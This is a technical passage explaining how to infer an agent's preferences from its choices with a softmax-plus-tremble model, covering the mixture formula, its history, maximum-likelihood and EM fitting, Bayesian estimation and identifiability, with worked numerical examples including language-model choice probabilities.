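# Inferring preferences from choices with a softmax-plus-tremble model

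## The model and the terms it needs

An observer must often infer an agent's preferences from its choices alone. Suppose an agent, either a person or a machine, faces the same two options a hundred times and picks A 97 times. The agent seems to prefer A, but the three choices of B have several possible explanations. A may be only somewhat better for the agent, so that it occasionally misjudges which option is better. A may be far better, and the agent pressed the wrong button three times. Or the agent's tastes may vary, and it really wanted B on those three occasions. An observer who chooses the wrong explanation will misjudge how much the agent values A over B and will make poor predictions about its choices when the stakes change.

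The softmax-plus-tremble model is a statistical model of choice that allows for both misjudgements and slips. The agent usually chooses by the softmax rule, under which serious mistakes are rare, but with a small probability it trembles and picks at random. Economists have used both kinds of error to model laboratory choices between gambles, and machine learning researchers use the softmax part to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

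### The mixture formula

The choice set S is the set of options the observer thinks the agent was choosing from, and |S| is the number of options in it. The utility u(a) is a number for how much the agent values option a. Only differences between utilities affect choice, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The preference order ranks the options by utility, without the sizes of the differences. Some observers need only the order, while others also need the sizes, for instance to predict what the agent will accept in a trade-off.

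Softmax chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(βu(a)). It is also called the logit, Luce or Boltzmann rule. The inverse temperature β measures how sharply choice follows utility. When β is zero, the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity, it always takes the best option. With two options, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))). The gap between A and B is β(u(A) − u(B)), which under softmax alone equals the log-odds of choosing A. Doubling β and halving every utility leaves the gap unchanged, so we can infer the gap from choices, but not β and the utilities separately. If the agent above followed softmax alone, the gap would be ln(97/3), about 3.5.

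The tremble probability ε is the probability that a choice comes from a uniform draw over the choice set, whatever the utilities. Psychologists call it the lapse rate. Putting the two together gives

P(a|S) = (1−ε)·exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)) + ε/|S|

with the sum over all options b in S. The factor 1−ε is the probability that the agent does not tremble. The fraction it multiplies is the softmax probability of a. The last term is the probability that the agent trembles and the draw happens to land on a.

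Because a tremble picks uniformly among the options, half of all trembles between two options land on the one the agent prefers. If trembles alone explain the three exceptions in a hundred, ε is therefore 0.06, not 0.03. Papers define the tremble probability differently. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, count only a reversed choice between two options as a mistake, so their mistake probability is ε/2. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses the uniform term for choice sets of any size, but its "tremble probability" α is the weight on choosing the best option, so ε is 1−α.

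Intermediate accounts fit the hundred choices equally well. An ε of 0.02 with a gap of 3.9 also predicts 97 choices of A, and so does an ε of 0.04 with a gap of 4.6. An agent with β = 0 or ε = 1 chooses uniformly whatever its preferences, so we can't infer them from its choices. A careful maximiser who is indifferent between all the options might also choose uniformly, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* counts that behaviour as fully rational.

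### Three places for randomness to enter

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared three accounts of why a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Randomness enters when the person forms the preference in the first account, calculates the values in the second, and carries out the choice in the third.

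In a random preference model, the agent draws a new preference for each choice and maximises it without error. The agent that took B three times therefore preferred B each time. If every preference it might draw ranks ten dollars above five, it never takes the five.

Fechner noise, named after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, enters when the agent calculates values. The preference stays fixed, but the agent misjudges how well each option satisfies it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*. A chooser picks one of several QR codes, each made of 441 black or white squares, and receives one euro for every black square in it. The chooser clearly wants the code with the most black squares, but in a few seconds it can sample perhaps four squares from each code, so it will sometimes pick one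 with fewer black squares than another. When there are two options, the Fechner agent picks A whenever u(A) − u(B) plus a random error is above zero. Normally distributed errors give a probit model, while errors from the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape with slightly heavier tails, give softmax.

A tremble is an error at the last step of a choice. The agent has a stable preference and has correctly worked out which option is best, but then it clicks the wrong box, confuses left with right or stops paying attention. Because the slip is unrelated to the options, its probability doesn't depend on them.

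The model in this report combines a tremble with logistic Fechner noise. Other combinations are possible, and a tremble combined with random preference fit best in Loomes and colleagues' data.

### Costly errors and cheap ones

The practical difference between a softmax error and a tremble is how each responds to cost. As the gap grows, the probability of a softmax error falls away roughly as exp(−gap). The probability of a tremble stays where it is. Two options and an ε of 0.02 give these figures:

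| Gap | Error probability, softmax alone | Error probability, mixture | Share of the mixture's errors due to trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0166 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0100 | 99.6% |

At a gap of 1 the tremble has little effect, because the agent would err more than a quarter of the time without it. At a gap of 10 nearly every error is a tremble. The last column gives the tremble responsibility for errors. A choice's tremble responsibility is the posterior probability that it was a tremble, which equals (ε/|S|) / P(a|S). Half of the errors are trembles at a gap of about 4.6. This is also approximately the largest possible log-odds of choosing A over B at this ε, because the agent still chooses B 1% of the time however much better A is, and odds of 99 to 1 are a log-odds of 4.6.

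The accounts that agreed about the hundred choices give different predictions when the stakes change. Suppose the utility difference between the options is halved for the agent that chose A 97 times. If its errors were all softmax errors, the gap drops from 3.5 to 1.7, and the agent should now choose B about 15 times in 100. If A was far better and the errors were all slips, it should still choose B 3 times in 100. If the difference is doubled instead, the error rate should be one in a thousand on the softmax account and still 3 in 100 on the slip account.

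People appear to differ in which kind of error dominates. Carbone and Hey used data from 80 subjects who made 100 choices between pairs of gambles, then answered the same 100 questions again some days later. They fitted nine theories of risky preference to each subject's answers, once with a constant error probability and once with normally distributed Fechner noise, and ranked the 18 resulting models after penalizing extra parameters. For some subjects, the top nine models in the first round of answers all had a constant error; for another, eight of the top nine had Fechner noise. They concluded that imposing one error account on everybody would be seriously misleading. Their result supports allowing either kind of error, but because they did not fit both to the same person at once, it leaves open whether any single person makes both.

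### Where the two parts come from

The softmax part goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed a condition on choice probabilities now known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose T is a subset of the choice set S, and a is an option in T. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing a from S equals the probability that the choice from S falls in T, times the probability of choosing a from T alone. Equivalently, the ratio of two options' probabilities is the same in every choice set that contains both. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of selection, the axiom holds exactly when there are numbers v(a) such that the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(v(a)). In the notation used here, v(a) is βu(a), and it is unique up to an added constant.

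In the 1970s, the econometrician Daniel McFadden gave the formula its other standard interpretation, as a random utility model. The agent adds an independent random error to the utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the errors follow the type I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the result is softmax. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues multiply the errors by a factor λ, which shrinks as the agent gets more time to choose. β is 1/λ, so a high β means small errors in valuation. These "errors" may instead be shifts in the agent's tastes from one occasion to the next. The algebra is the same in both cases, and choice frequencies from a single choice set cannot distinguish them.

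Trembles come from game theory. Reinhard Selten's 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, dealt with equilibria that prescribe foolish behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. The usual definition of equilibrium allows this because the behaviour doesn't affect the players' payoffs. Selten had the players make unintended moves with a small probability, so that play sometimes reaches every part of the game, and kept only the equilibria that survive as this probability goes to zero. His definition doesn't restrict which mistakes are more probable. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, added such a restriction to define proper equilibrium, in which a mistake that lowers a player's payoff more must be far less probable than one that lowers it less. In the mixture, the tremble corresponds to Selten's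 mistakes and softmax to Myerson's, since softmax also makes worse mistakes less probable.

Game theorists use trembles, which are small probabilities of error, to rule out some equilibria, and then let those probabilities go to zero. Economists began estimating the tremble probability when they needed to measure how well theories fit data. Laboratory subjects kept making choices that violated expected utility theory, and rival theories multiplied. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected that the usual tests counted the answers a theory predicted correctly and ignored any pattern in the rest. They instead fitted the theories by maximum likelihood, which requires every answer to have some probability, even one the theory rules out. To meet this requirement, they assumed that a subject errs at the same rate on every question.

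### What justifies the softmax form

Many choice rules make large mistakes rare, so the exponential form needs a justification. The strongest is that it follows from a few conditions that each look reasonable. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it this way for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Two of the paper's conditions fix the choice rule: the ratio of the probabilities of two options may depend only on the difference between their values, and a better option must have a higher probability than a worse one.

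The exponential form follows from this. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two options' choice probabilities when their values differ by d. Suppose the value of a exceeds that of b by d₁, and the value of b exceeds that of c by d₂. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exp(βd) with β > 0, which give softmax. The rest of his theorem concerns the value of having a choice at all, which matters when one action leads to another.

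The argument depends on the third option. With only a and b, there is no third ratio to agree with, so probit or any other increasing curve with the right symmetry meets the conditions as well as softmax does. This limits the argument, because much preference data consists of comparisons between two options. For such data, softmax is a convention, and choosing it is harmless unless the tails of the curve matter.

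Pitis also collects derivations from other starting points. John Yellott showed in 1977 that when independent errors from one common distribution are added to the utilities of three or more options, Luce's constant ratios hold only if the errors are Gumbel. Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay reached the same formula in 2015 from an agent that gives up some utility to learn about its options. These derivations agree, but they tend to assume constant ratios, or something that implies them, from the start. Pitis offers his conditions as rules for how a designed agent should choose. To test whether people choose that way, an observer can fix two options and check whether the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities changes when other options are added or removed.

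Both the softmax and the tremble depend on what the observer counts as one option. A well-known example is what economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. In Pitis's version, a language model picks among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases and 9% on the other response, even though there are only two substantively different choices. Adding a tremble doesn't change this, because a uniform draw also picks a paraphrase ten times in eleven.

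The link between softmax and ordinary preference is also looser than it may seem. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved that choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when the options with any chance of selection are the best ones under some preference, and ties between them are broken randomly in a consistent way. Softmax gives every option some chance, so on this interpretation a softmax agent is indifferent between all of them, and only the frequency with which it breaks ties each way carries information about its utilities.

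### A tremble breaks the constant ratios

Adding a tremble destroys Luce's property. Pitis notes the failure for ε-greedy choice, a rule common in reinforcement learning that takes the best action with probability 1−ε and otherwise draws uniformly. That rule is the mixture with β at infinity. For finite β the algebra is just as simple. Multiplying the probabilities of a and b by Σ exp(βu) / (1−ε) gives

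P(a|S) / P(b|S) = (exp(βu(a)) + k) / (exp(βu(b)) + k)

where k is ε/(1−ε) times the average of exp(βu) over the choice set. With ε at zero, k vanishes and the ratio is the same everywhere. With ε above zero, k changes whenever a new option shifts the average. A good newcomer raises k and pulls the ratio towards 1, and a poor one lowers k and pushes it away.

The effect can be large. Let the gap between A and B be 10 and ε be 0.02. Softmax alone makes A about 22,000 times as probable as B in any choice set. Under the mixture, the ratio is 99 when A and B are the only options. It falls to 74 if a third option as good as A is added, and rises to 147 if the third option is as bad as B. With a gap of 1, adding a third option as good as A moves the ratio only from 2.66 to 2.65. An observer who can vary the choice set may use these shifts to estimate ε, provided some gaps are wide.

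The axioms therefore support only the softmax part of the model. The reason to add the tremble is that people and machines make mistakes that depend little on the stakes. Within any one choice set, the mixture still gives a better option a strictly higher probability than a worse one, so with enough data, ranking the options by how often they are chosen recovers the preference order. Under ε-greedy choice, this ranking doesn't recover the full order, because every option below the best has the same probability.

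### Running the model backwards

The formula gives the probability of a choice from an agent's preferences, so an observer has to work backwards to infer preferences from choices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of utilities given the observed choices is proportional to its prior probability times the product of P(a|S) over those choices. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference from an agent's behaviour, recovering a reward function, which is a numerical description of what the agent is after. Reward learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead. People say which of two responses from a language model they prefer, and a second model learns to score responses in a way that predicts their answers. Pitis notes that softmax choice underlies a standard method of each kind, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the Bradley–Terry model of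 pairwise comparison.

Including a tremble in the observer's model can limit how much a single odd choice changes the estimate. Suppose the true gap is 10 and the agent takes B through a misclick. Under softmax alone, this choice has a probability of 0.000045, so the observer will reject a wide gap rather than accept such an unlikely event. With ε at 0.02, the probability is 0.0100, about 220 times as high, and the estimate can stay close to what it would be from the other choices alone.

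## Fitting utilities to a set of choices

Suppose an observer offers an agent each pair from three items, A, B and C, 100 times. The agent takes A over B 84 times, B over C 84 times and A over C 93 times. The preference order is plainly A, B, C, but the estimated gaps in utility depend on the model. Softmax alone puts neighbouring items about 1.50 apart. The mixture puts them about 2.00 apart and estimates that the agent trembles on 11% of its choices. Both estimates come from maximum likelihood, the usual method, which finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable.

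### Recording the choices and fixing the scale

The record must have one entry per choice, listing the option the agent took and the full choice set. The choice set is necessary because both terms of the formula depend on the options the agent didn't take. An observer who treats repeated choices as independent can pool entries with the same choice set, so the 300 entries here reduce to three counts.

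Because only utility differences affect choice, the observer can set one utility to zero, here u(C). The observer also sets β to one, because β and the utilities can't be estimated separately from choices. Without these conventions, infinitely many answers fit equally well, and a fitting program may never settle on one. With β at one, the gap between two items is the difference between their utilities. But the utilities are then measured in units of the agent's own noise. If one agent's gaps are twice another's, the first agent may care twice as much, or it may just choose more carefully.

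Sometimes the observer already knows the values, for instance because the options are sums of money, and needs to estimate β. Reverdy and Leonard (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, treat this as the simplest case of their method. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a language model's decisions in the same way, with one sensitivity parameter that corresponds to β. The paper uses softmax rather than probit because under softmax the log-odds are linear in the value difference, with the sensitivity as the slope.

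### The likelihood

Let qᵢ be the softmax probability of the option the agent took in choice i, and Sᵢ the choice set. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(u, ε) = Σ ln[(1−ε)·qᵢ + ε/|Sᵢ|]

with the sum over all recorded choices.

With ε at zero, each term becomes the utility of the chosen option minus ln Σ exp(u(b)). The first part is linear in the utilities and the second is convex, so the sum is concave. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and any standard optimiser will find one. Reverdy and Leonard's condition for a unique maximum is that the options differ in enough ways across the record to tell the parameters apart. For example, if the agent had never compared C with anything, no amount of data on A and B would determine C's utility.

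At the top, the softmax model must predict as many choices of each item as the agent made. The agent took A 177 times in 200 opportunities. The counts for A–B and B–C are the same, so both gaps equal some number g. Writing σ(g) for 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the condition is

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.77

which gives g = 1.50 and a log-likelihood of −114.14.

The mixture has three free numbers (two gaps and ε) and three frequencies to match, so it can match them exactly. That requires

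(1−ε)(σ(g) − ½) = 0.34 and (1−ε)(σ(2g) − ½) = 0.43.

Dividing one equation by the other removes ε and leaves a ratio of 1.265, which gives g = 2.00. Then 1−ε = 0.34/0.381, so ε = 0.108. The model has as many parameters as there are frequencies to fit, so its perfect fit is not evidence for the tremble. Its log-likelihood is −113.30, which is 0.84 higher than that of softmax alone, a gain small enough to be chance.

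Splitting the errors by source shows why leaving out the tremble shrinks the gaps:

| Pair | Errors in 100 choices | Trembles, under the mixture | Softmax errors, under the mixture | Errors predicted by softmax alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 16 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 18.3 |
| B–C | 16 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 18.3 |
| A–C | 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

Under the mixture, most of the seven choices of C over A are trembles. Softmax alone attributes all seven to misjudgements of value, but with a gap of 4 it predicts fewer than two. The fit therefore narrows the A–C gap to 3.00. This also narrows the two neighbouring gaps, which add up to the A–C gap, even though the model then predicts more errors on those pairs than the agent made. The neighbouring pairs also contribute to the narrowing, because a third of the 16 errors in their 84 to 16 split are trembles, which lowers the log-odds to 1.66, below 2.00.

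### Expectation-maximisation

An observer who knew which choices were trembles could estimate ε as the fraction of trembles and estimate the utilities by fitting an ordinary softmax to the remaining choices. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm instead assigns each choice a probability of being a tremble and improves these probabilities in rounds.

Let zᵢ be 1 if choice i was a tremble and 0 if it wasn't. With the labels known, the log-likelihood would be

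Σ { zᵢ ln(ε/|Sᵢ|) + (1−zᵢ)[ln(1−ε) + ln qᵢ] }.

The E-step replaces each zᵢ by its expected value under the current parameters. This is the tremble responsibility,

rᵢ = (ε/|Sᵢ|) / P(aᵢ|Sᵢ),

where aᵢ is the option the agent took. The M-step then maximises the resulting expression. The terms in ε are ln ε times the sum of the rᵢ, plus ln(1−ε) times the sum of the (1−rᵢ), and their maximum is at the mean responsibility. The terms in the utilities are Σ(1−rᵢ) ln qᵢ. This is a softmax log-likelihood in which each choice has weight 1−rᵢ, so a choice that is probably a slip counts for little. It is concave, so each M-step is as easy as an ordinary softmax fit.

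A full round can't lower the true log-likelihood. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the parameters, the M-step expression is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current parameter values. Raising the expression from its current value therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much.

The algorithm starts from the softmax gaps of 1.50 and a guess of 0.10 for ε. The E-step gives each choice of C over A a responsibility of 0.54 and each choice of B over A 0.23. The choices that agree with the preference order get about 0.06. The responsibilities sum to 27.1, so the new ε is 27.1/300, or 0.090. The weighted softmax fit widens the gaps to 1.79, and the log-likelihood rises from −115.50 to −113.46. Near the maximum, each round closes only 4 or 5% of the remaining distance, so the algorithm needs dozens more rounds to reach gaps of 2.00 and an ε of 0.108. At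 those values, the responsibility is 0.77 for a choice of C over A and 0.34 for a choice of B over A.

For a problem this small, a general-purpose optimiser is usually faster than EM, provided it keeps ε between 0 and 1. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024), which fits models with trembles to choices between lotteries, keeps ε in range by optimising over an unrestricted number and passing it through the logistic function. EM is useful when the observer already has a softmax program that accepts weights, or when the model has many parts. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, use it to fit mixtures of softmax choosers with hundreds of different tastes, a task for which they consider standard gradient methods too slow. A tremble is a softmax choice with all utilities equal, so the tremble model is also a mixture of softmax choosers,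 with only two types, one of which the observer knows in advance. *The EM-algorithm and the Method of Moments in Softmax Mixture Models* (2024) studies such mixtures more generally.

### Why one starting point is not enough

The mixture's log-likelihood isn't concave. As the utility gap in favour of A widens, the log-probability of choosing B falls and then levels off at ln(ε/2), which a concave function can't do. This levelling off protects the estimate from a misclick. It also makes it possible for the fit to treat a whole group of choices as slips, and there may be several groups it could treat this way.

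Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent takes A over B ten times, B over C ten times and C over A ten times. Softmax alone fits these choices best with equal utilities, which give a log-likelihood of −20.79. The mixture can get up to −19.10 with very wide utility gaps, ε set to 2/3 and all ten choices in one pair treated as trembles. That pair can be any of the three, so the likelihood has three equally high peaks, each with a different preference order. EM finds none of them if it starts from equal utilities, because every choice then has the same responsibility and the weighted fit returns equal utilities again.

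The remedy is to run the fit from the softmax solution with several values of ε, and from some random utilities, and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If different starts give different preference orders with nearly the same likelihood, the observer should report all of them. Vij and Krueger also check how much their results depend on the starting values. In the 84/84/93 example, more starts can't raise the likelihood, because the fit already matches all three frequencies exactly.

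### Reporting uncertainty

The usual standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. The sharper the peak, the smaller the error. For softmax alone, each gap between neighbouring utilities is estimated at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.23. For the mixture, each gap is estimated at 2.00, with a standard error of 0.55, and ε at 0.108, with a standard error of 0.076. The gaps have larger errors in the mixture because wider gaps with more trembles produce nearly the same choice frequencies as narrower gaps with fewer trembles.

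These standard errors assume that estimates are normally distributed around the true values. Reverdy and Leonard checked this for softmax without a tremble. They simulated an agent with ten options and a known β, repeating the simulation 100 times at each sample size. Beyond about 100 choices, the theoretical and simulated intervals nearly coincided. In small samples, the average estimate of β was too high. They also simulated an agent so unsure of its rewards that it made most of its first 100 choices almost at random. For two of the three parameters, the intervals were then many orders of magnitude wider than the parameter values.

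The normal approximation is poor for the tremble probability ε, even with 300 choices. Its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.26, but a probability can't be negative. A better interval comes from fixing ε at one value after another, refitting the utilities each time, and keeping every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. In the example, this interval runs from 0 to about 0.26. Over that range, the best-fitting gap between neighbouring utilities rises from 1.50 to about 3.3, so reporting only "2.00" leaves out much of the uncertainty.

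If an agent never errs, widening the gaps between utilities always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no finite peak and the estimates grow without bound. For some individuals in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, the best fit had no noise and no trembles, and any risk attitude within a range was consistent with all their choices. The observer can then report the range, but any single number would be arbitrary.

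### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian observer adds a prior distribution for the utilities and for ε. Independent normal priors are common for utilities, and a beta distribution suits ε because it covers the interval from 0 to 1. A Beta(1, 9) prior, for instance, has a mean of 0.1 and favours small values. The posterior has no simple formula, so the observer uses a computer to draw a large sample from it.

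One sampler closely follows EM. It labels each choice a tremble with probability rᵢ, draws ε from a beta distribution updated by the number of trembles and non-trembles, and then draws new utilities given the choices it labelled as deliberate. It repeats these steps thousands of times. Another sampler uses the mixture formula directly, without labels. With either, each draw is a complete set of utilities, so the share of draws in which A has higher utility than B is the posterior probability that the agent prefers A. Like optimisers, samplers can get stuck on one peak, so they also need several starting points.

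The posterior is most useful when data are scarce. Bland's online chapter *Probabilistic models of behavior* fits a softmax model to the choices of one person who divided money between two assets under 22 different budgets. The posterior estimate of the person's risk aversion is 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.79. The estimate of the inverse temperature is 19.5, with an interval from 5.6 to 37.8. The 22 choices were therefore enough to estimate the preference fairly well but gave little information about the noise.

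A posterior also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. If earlier tasks had convinced the observer that ε is 0.05, the best-fitting gap between neighbouring utilities in the three-item example would be 1.72 instead of 2.00. The log-likelihood would be −113.57, so the model would fit the data almost as well. A prior on the tremble probability is in effect also a prior on the utilities, so the observer should state it and try others.

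Maximum likelihood is quicker than computing a full posterior, needs no prior, and works well when there are many choices and ε is well away from zero. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, note that it is the traditional way to fit random utility models. They favour a posterior partly because its uncertainty can guide decisions, such as which comparison to ask about next. Reverdy and Leonard describe a compromise, maximising the likelihood times the prior, which keeps the estimates finite when an agent never errs but gives a single estimate rather than a distribution.

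### How much one choice can say

Most observers have far fewer than 300 choices to work with. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studied what people infer from one choice. It suggested that people run a choice model backwards, from choices to preferences, and illustrated the calculation with a person who takes candy X when candies A and B are also on offer. Each candy has a utility of 1 with prior probability 0.6, or 2 with probability 0.4. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each of the eight combinations of utilities by the softmax probability of taking X, then rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that X has a utility of 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

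Their choice model is softmax with β = 1 and no tremble. Adding a tremble would matter little in this case. All three candies are equally likely choices before the observer knows the utilities, so the tremble's responsibility for the choice equals ε. An ε of 0.108 would lower the result from 0.56 to 0.54.

For the main experiment they drew up 47 choices between bags of one or more candies, in which the chosen bag always contained candy X. They gave 43 students the choices on cards and asked them to rank the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked X. Another 42 students ranked the same choices, with electric shocks in place of candies, by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The model added up the utilities in each bag, used normal priors with a mean of 4 for candies and −4 for shocks, and ordered the choices by the posterior mean utility of X. None of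 its parameters were fitted to the students' answers. The rank correlation between the model's order and the average human order was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

How much a choice reveals depends heavily on the options the person turned down. Taking X plus three other candies over a single candy is almost no evidence of a preference for X, since nearly anyone would do it. The students ranked a choice of X alone over a bag of four other candies as the strongest evidence. Averaged over the paper's priors on utilities, softmax gives that choice a probability of only about 0.7%. If the model included a tremble with an ε of just 0.02, the posterior probability that the choice was a tremble would be about 0.6, and the mixture would rank it below a choice of X over a bag of three. The students' ranking suggests they didn't suspect a slip.

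People also expected choosers to be imperfect. In a further experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if the chooser always maximised utility, such as the same choice made once and made repeatedly. In all eight comparisons, they judged the evidence to be stronger in the case where it is stronger under the softmax model. Repeating a choice can strengthen the evidence only if the chooser might have chosen differently.

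The experiments support softmax as an account of how observers reason, but they are not evidence that people choose by softmax, because the choosers were imaginary. They also can't settle the exact form of the noise, because a probit version of the model reached correlations of 0.97 and 0.90. The shock results are weaker than the average suggests, because for 21 of the 39 students Jern and colleagues analysed, a regression on a single surface feature of the choices matched or beat the model. However, the regression's weights were fitted to each student's answers, and the model's were not.

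### Fitting to probabilities instead of choices

With a language model, the observer may not need to sample choices. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, so if the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the observer can read each answer's probability directly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use these probabilities to recover preferences they had trained into a model. They trained it to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They then estimated each character's weights from only 16 decisions.

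Standard logistic regression requires a definite answer to each question, so they enter every decision twice, once as a choice of A weighted by the model's probability of choosing A, and once as a choice of B with the remaining weight. They argue that this keeps information that would be lost by recording only the choice, since a 98% probability of A is more informative about the preferences than a 52% one. For their larger model, the correlation between the recovered and trained weights reached 0.92.

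The method removes sampling error, because it gives the estimate that endless sampling of the same questions would approach. It doesn't remove the effect of a tremble. If a model's probabilities were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.93 for the three pairs in the example, a softmax fit to them would give the same shrunken gaps of 1.50. An observer who wants the sizes of the gaps should fit the mixture to the probabilities instead. This problem affects Atkinson and colleagues less, because they rescale the five weights so that the largest is 100, which cancels any shrinkage common to all of them.

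Their regression also penalises large weights, with the same effect as a standard normal prior on each. Without such a penalty, the weights could grow almost without limit when a model is nearly certain of every answer. The usual standard errors don't apply because the weighted copies are not independent observations. The remaining uncertainty comes from which 16 questions the observer asked. Repeating the fit with different questions measures this uncertainty.

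## Separating the tremble rate from the softmax noise

Recording more choices reduces only some of the uncertainty in a fit. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Whether the tremble probability ε is identifiable depends on which questions the observer asks, and when it isn't, the sizes of the utility gaps between options usually aren't either.

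### What choices never reveal

Choice probabilities depend only on ε and on the differences between utilities multiplied by β, so we can't identify the zero point of utility or separate β from the scale of the utilities from any set of questions. In sequential decisions, even more reward functions produce the same behaviour.

The observer can, however, compare one agent's noise across conditions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if a softmax agent's utilities stay the same across several deadlines, fixing the unit of utility also fixes the noise at each deadline. If the log-odds of A over B are 1 after two seconds of thought and 2 after ten, β has doubled. Their formula also adds an initial bias to each option's βu(a), such as an advantage for whatever the agent saw first. The observer can infer only the sum from choices at one deadline. To separate the two, the observer also needs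 choices made with no time to think, when only the bias operates.

### One choice set is not enough

Take again the agent that chose A over B 97 times in 100. For any ε below 0.06, some gap reproduces that frequency exactly:

gap = ln[(0.97 − ε/2) / (0.03 − ε/2)]

| ε | Fitted gap | Choices of B in 100 if the utility difference halves | Choices of B in 100 if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 15.0 | 0.1 |
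| 0.02 | 3.87 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 4.55 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.24 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | unbounded | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All five rows fit the hundred choices equally well, as they would a million choices in the same proportion. Their predictions differ only for choices the observer hasn't seen.

Adding options to the same choice set doesn't help identify ε. A set of three options gives two independent frequencies, since the three must sum to one, but the model has three unknowns (two gaps and ε). In general, n options give n−1 independent frequencies, which is always one fewer than the number of unknowns.

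The missing equation leaves some utility gaps less certain than others. Suppose an agent choosing among A, B and C takes them 70, 25 and 5 times in 100. Subtracting ε/3 from each frequency leaves the part due to softmax, which must be positive, so ε can be anything from 0 up to just below 0.15. As ε increases over that range, the gap between A and B rises only from 1.03 to 1.18, while the gap between B and C starts at 1.61 and grows without limit. An observer who cares only about the gap between A and B could therefore leave ε unestimated.

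### The order survives

The preference order is identifiable from a single choice set even though the sizes aren't. For two options in the same set, the tremble terms cancel:

P(a|S) − P(b|S) = (1−ε)·[exp(βu(a)) − exp(βu(b))] / Σ exp(βu)

If ε is below one and β is above zero, this difference is positive exactly when u(a) is greater than u(b). The observer doesn't need to know ε, which may differ between choice sets.

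If ε is the same for all pairs, the observer can also rank the utility gaps. The probability of choosing the better option in a pair rises with the gap, so if the agent chooses A over B more reliably than C over D, the first gap is wider. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that when the options form a continuum, such as amounts of money, and utility is continuous, a complete ranking of utility differences determines the utilities up to their zero point and unit. In principle, an observer with enough options and unlimited data could therefore recover the gaps' relative sizes without estimating ε.

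Utilities are harder to estimate from finite data, especially for options the agent rarely takes. Trembles alone give every option a probability of ε/|S|. If the agent takes an option no more often than that, trembles can account for all of those choices, and the option's best-fitting utility is minus infinity. The data then give only an upper bound on its utility.

Suppose there are ten options, the tremble rate ε is 0.10, and two of the poor options would have softmax probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. Their utilities differ by 2.3 in units of the agent's noise, but trembles raise their choice probabilities to 0.0109 and 0.0101. The observer would need about 128,000 choices for the expected difference in counts to reach two standard deviations, compared with about 5,400 without trembles. The observer should instead offer the two poor options as a pair. The agent then takes the better one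 87% of the time, and 20 choices are usually enough to rank them.

Very wide gaps are hard to measure for the same reason, even when the observer knows ε. With a true gap of 6 and a known ε of 0.10, a thousand choices between A and B estimate the gap with a standard error of about 3.2. If the observer can find two options that divide the gap into three steps of 2, splitting the thousand choices among the three neighbouring pairs reduces the standard error for the whole gap to about 0.37.

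### Easy choices reveal the tremble

The most direct way to identify ε is to offer choices that the agent could hardly get wrong by misjudgement, such as ten dollars or nothing. As the gap in value between the options widens, the probability of taking the better one rises towards 1−ε/2, so the remaining error rate approaches half the tremble probability.

Choices between nearly equal options can't do this job. When the utility difference d is small, the probability of taking the better option is approximately

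½ + (1−ε)βd/4

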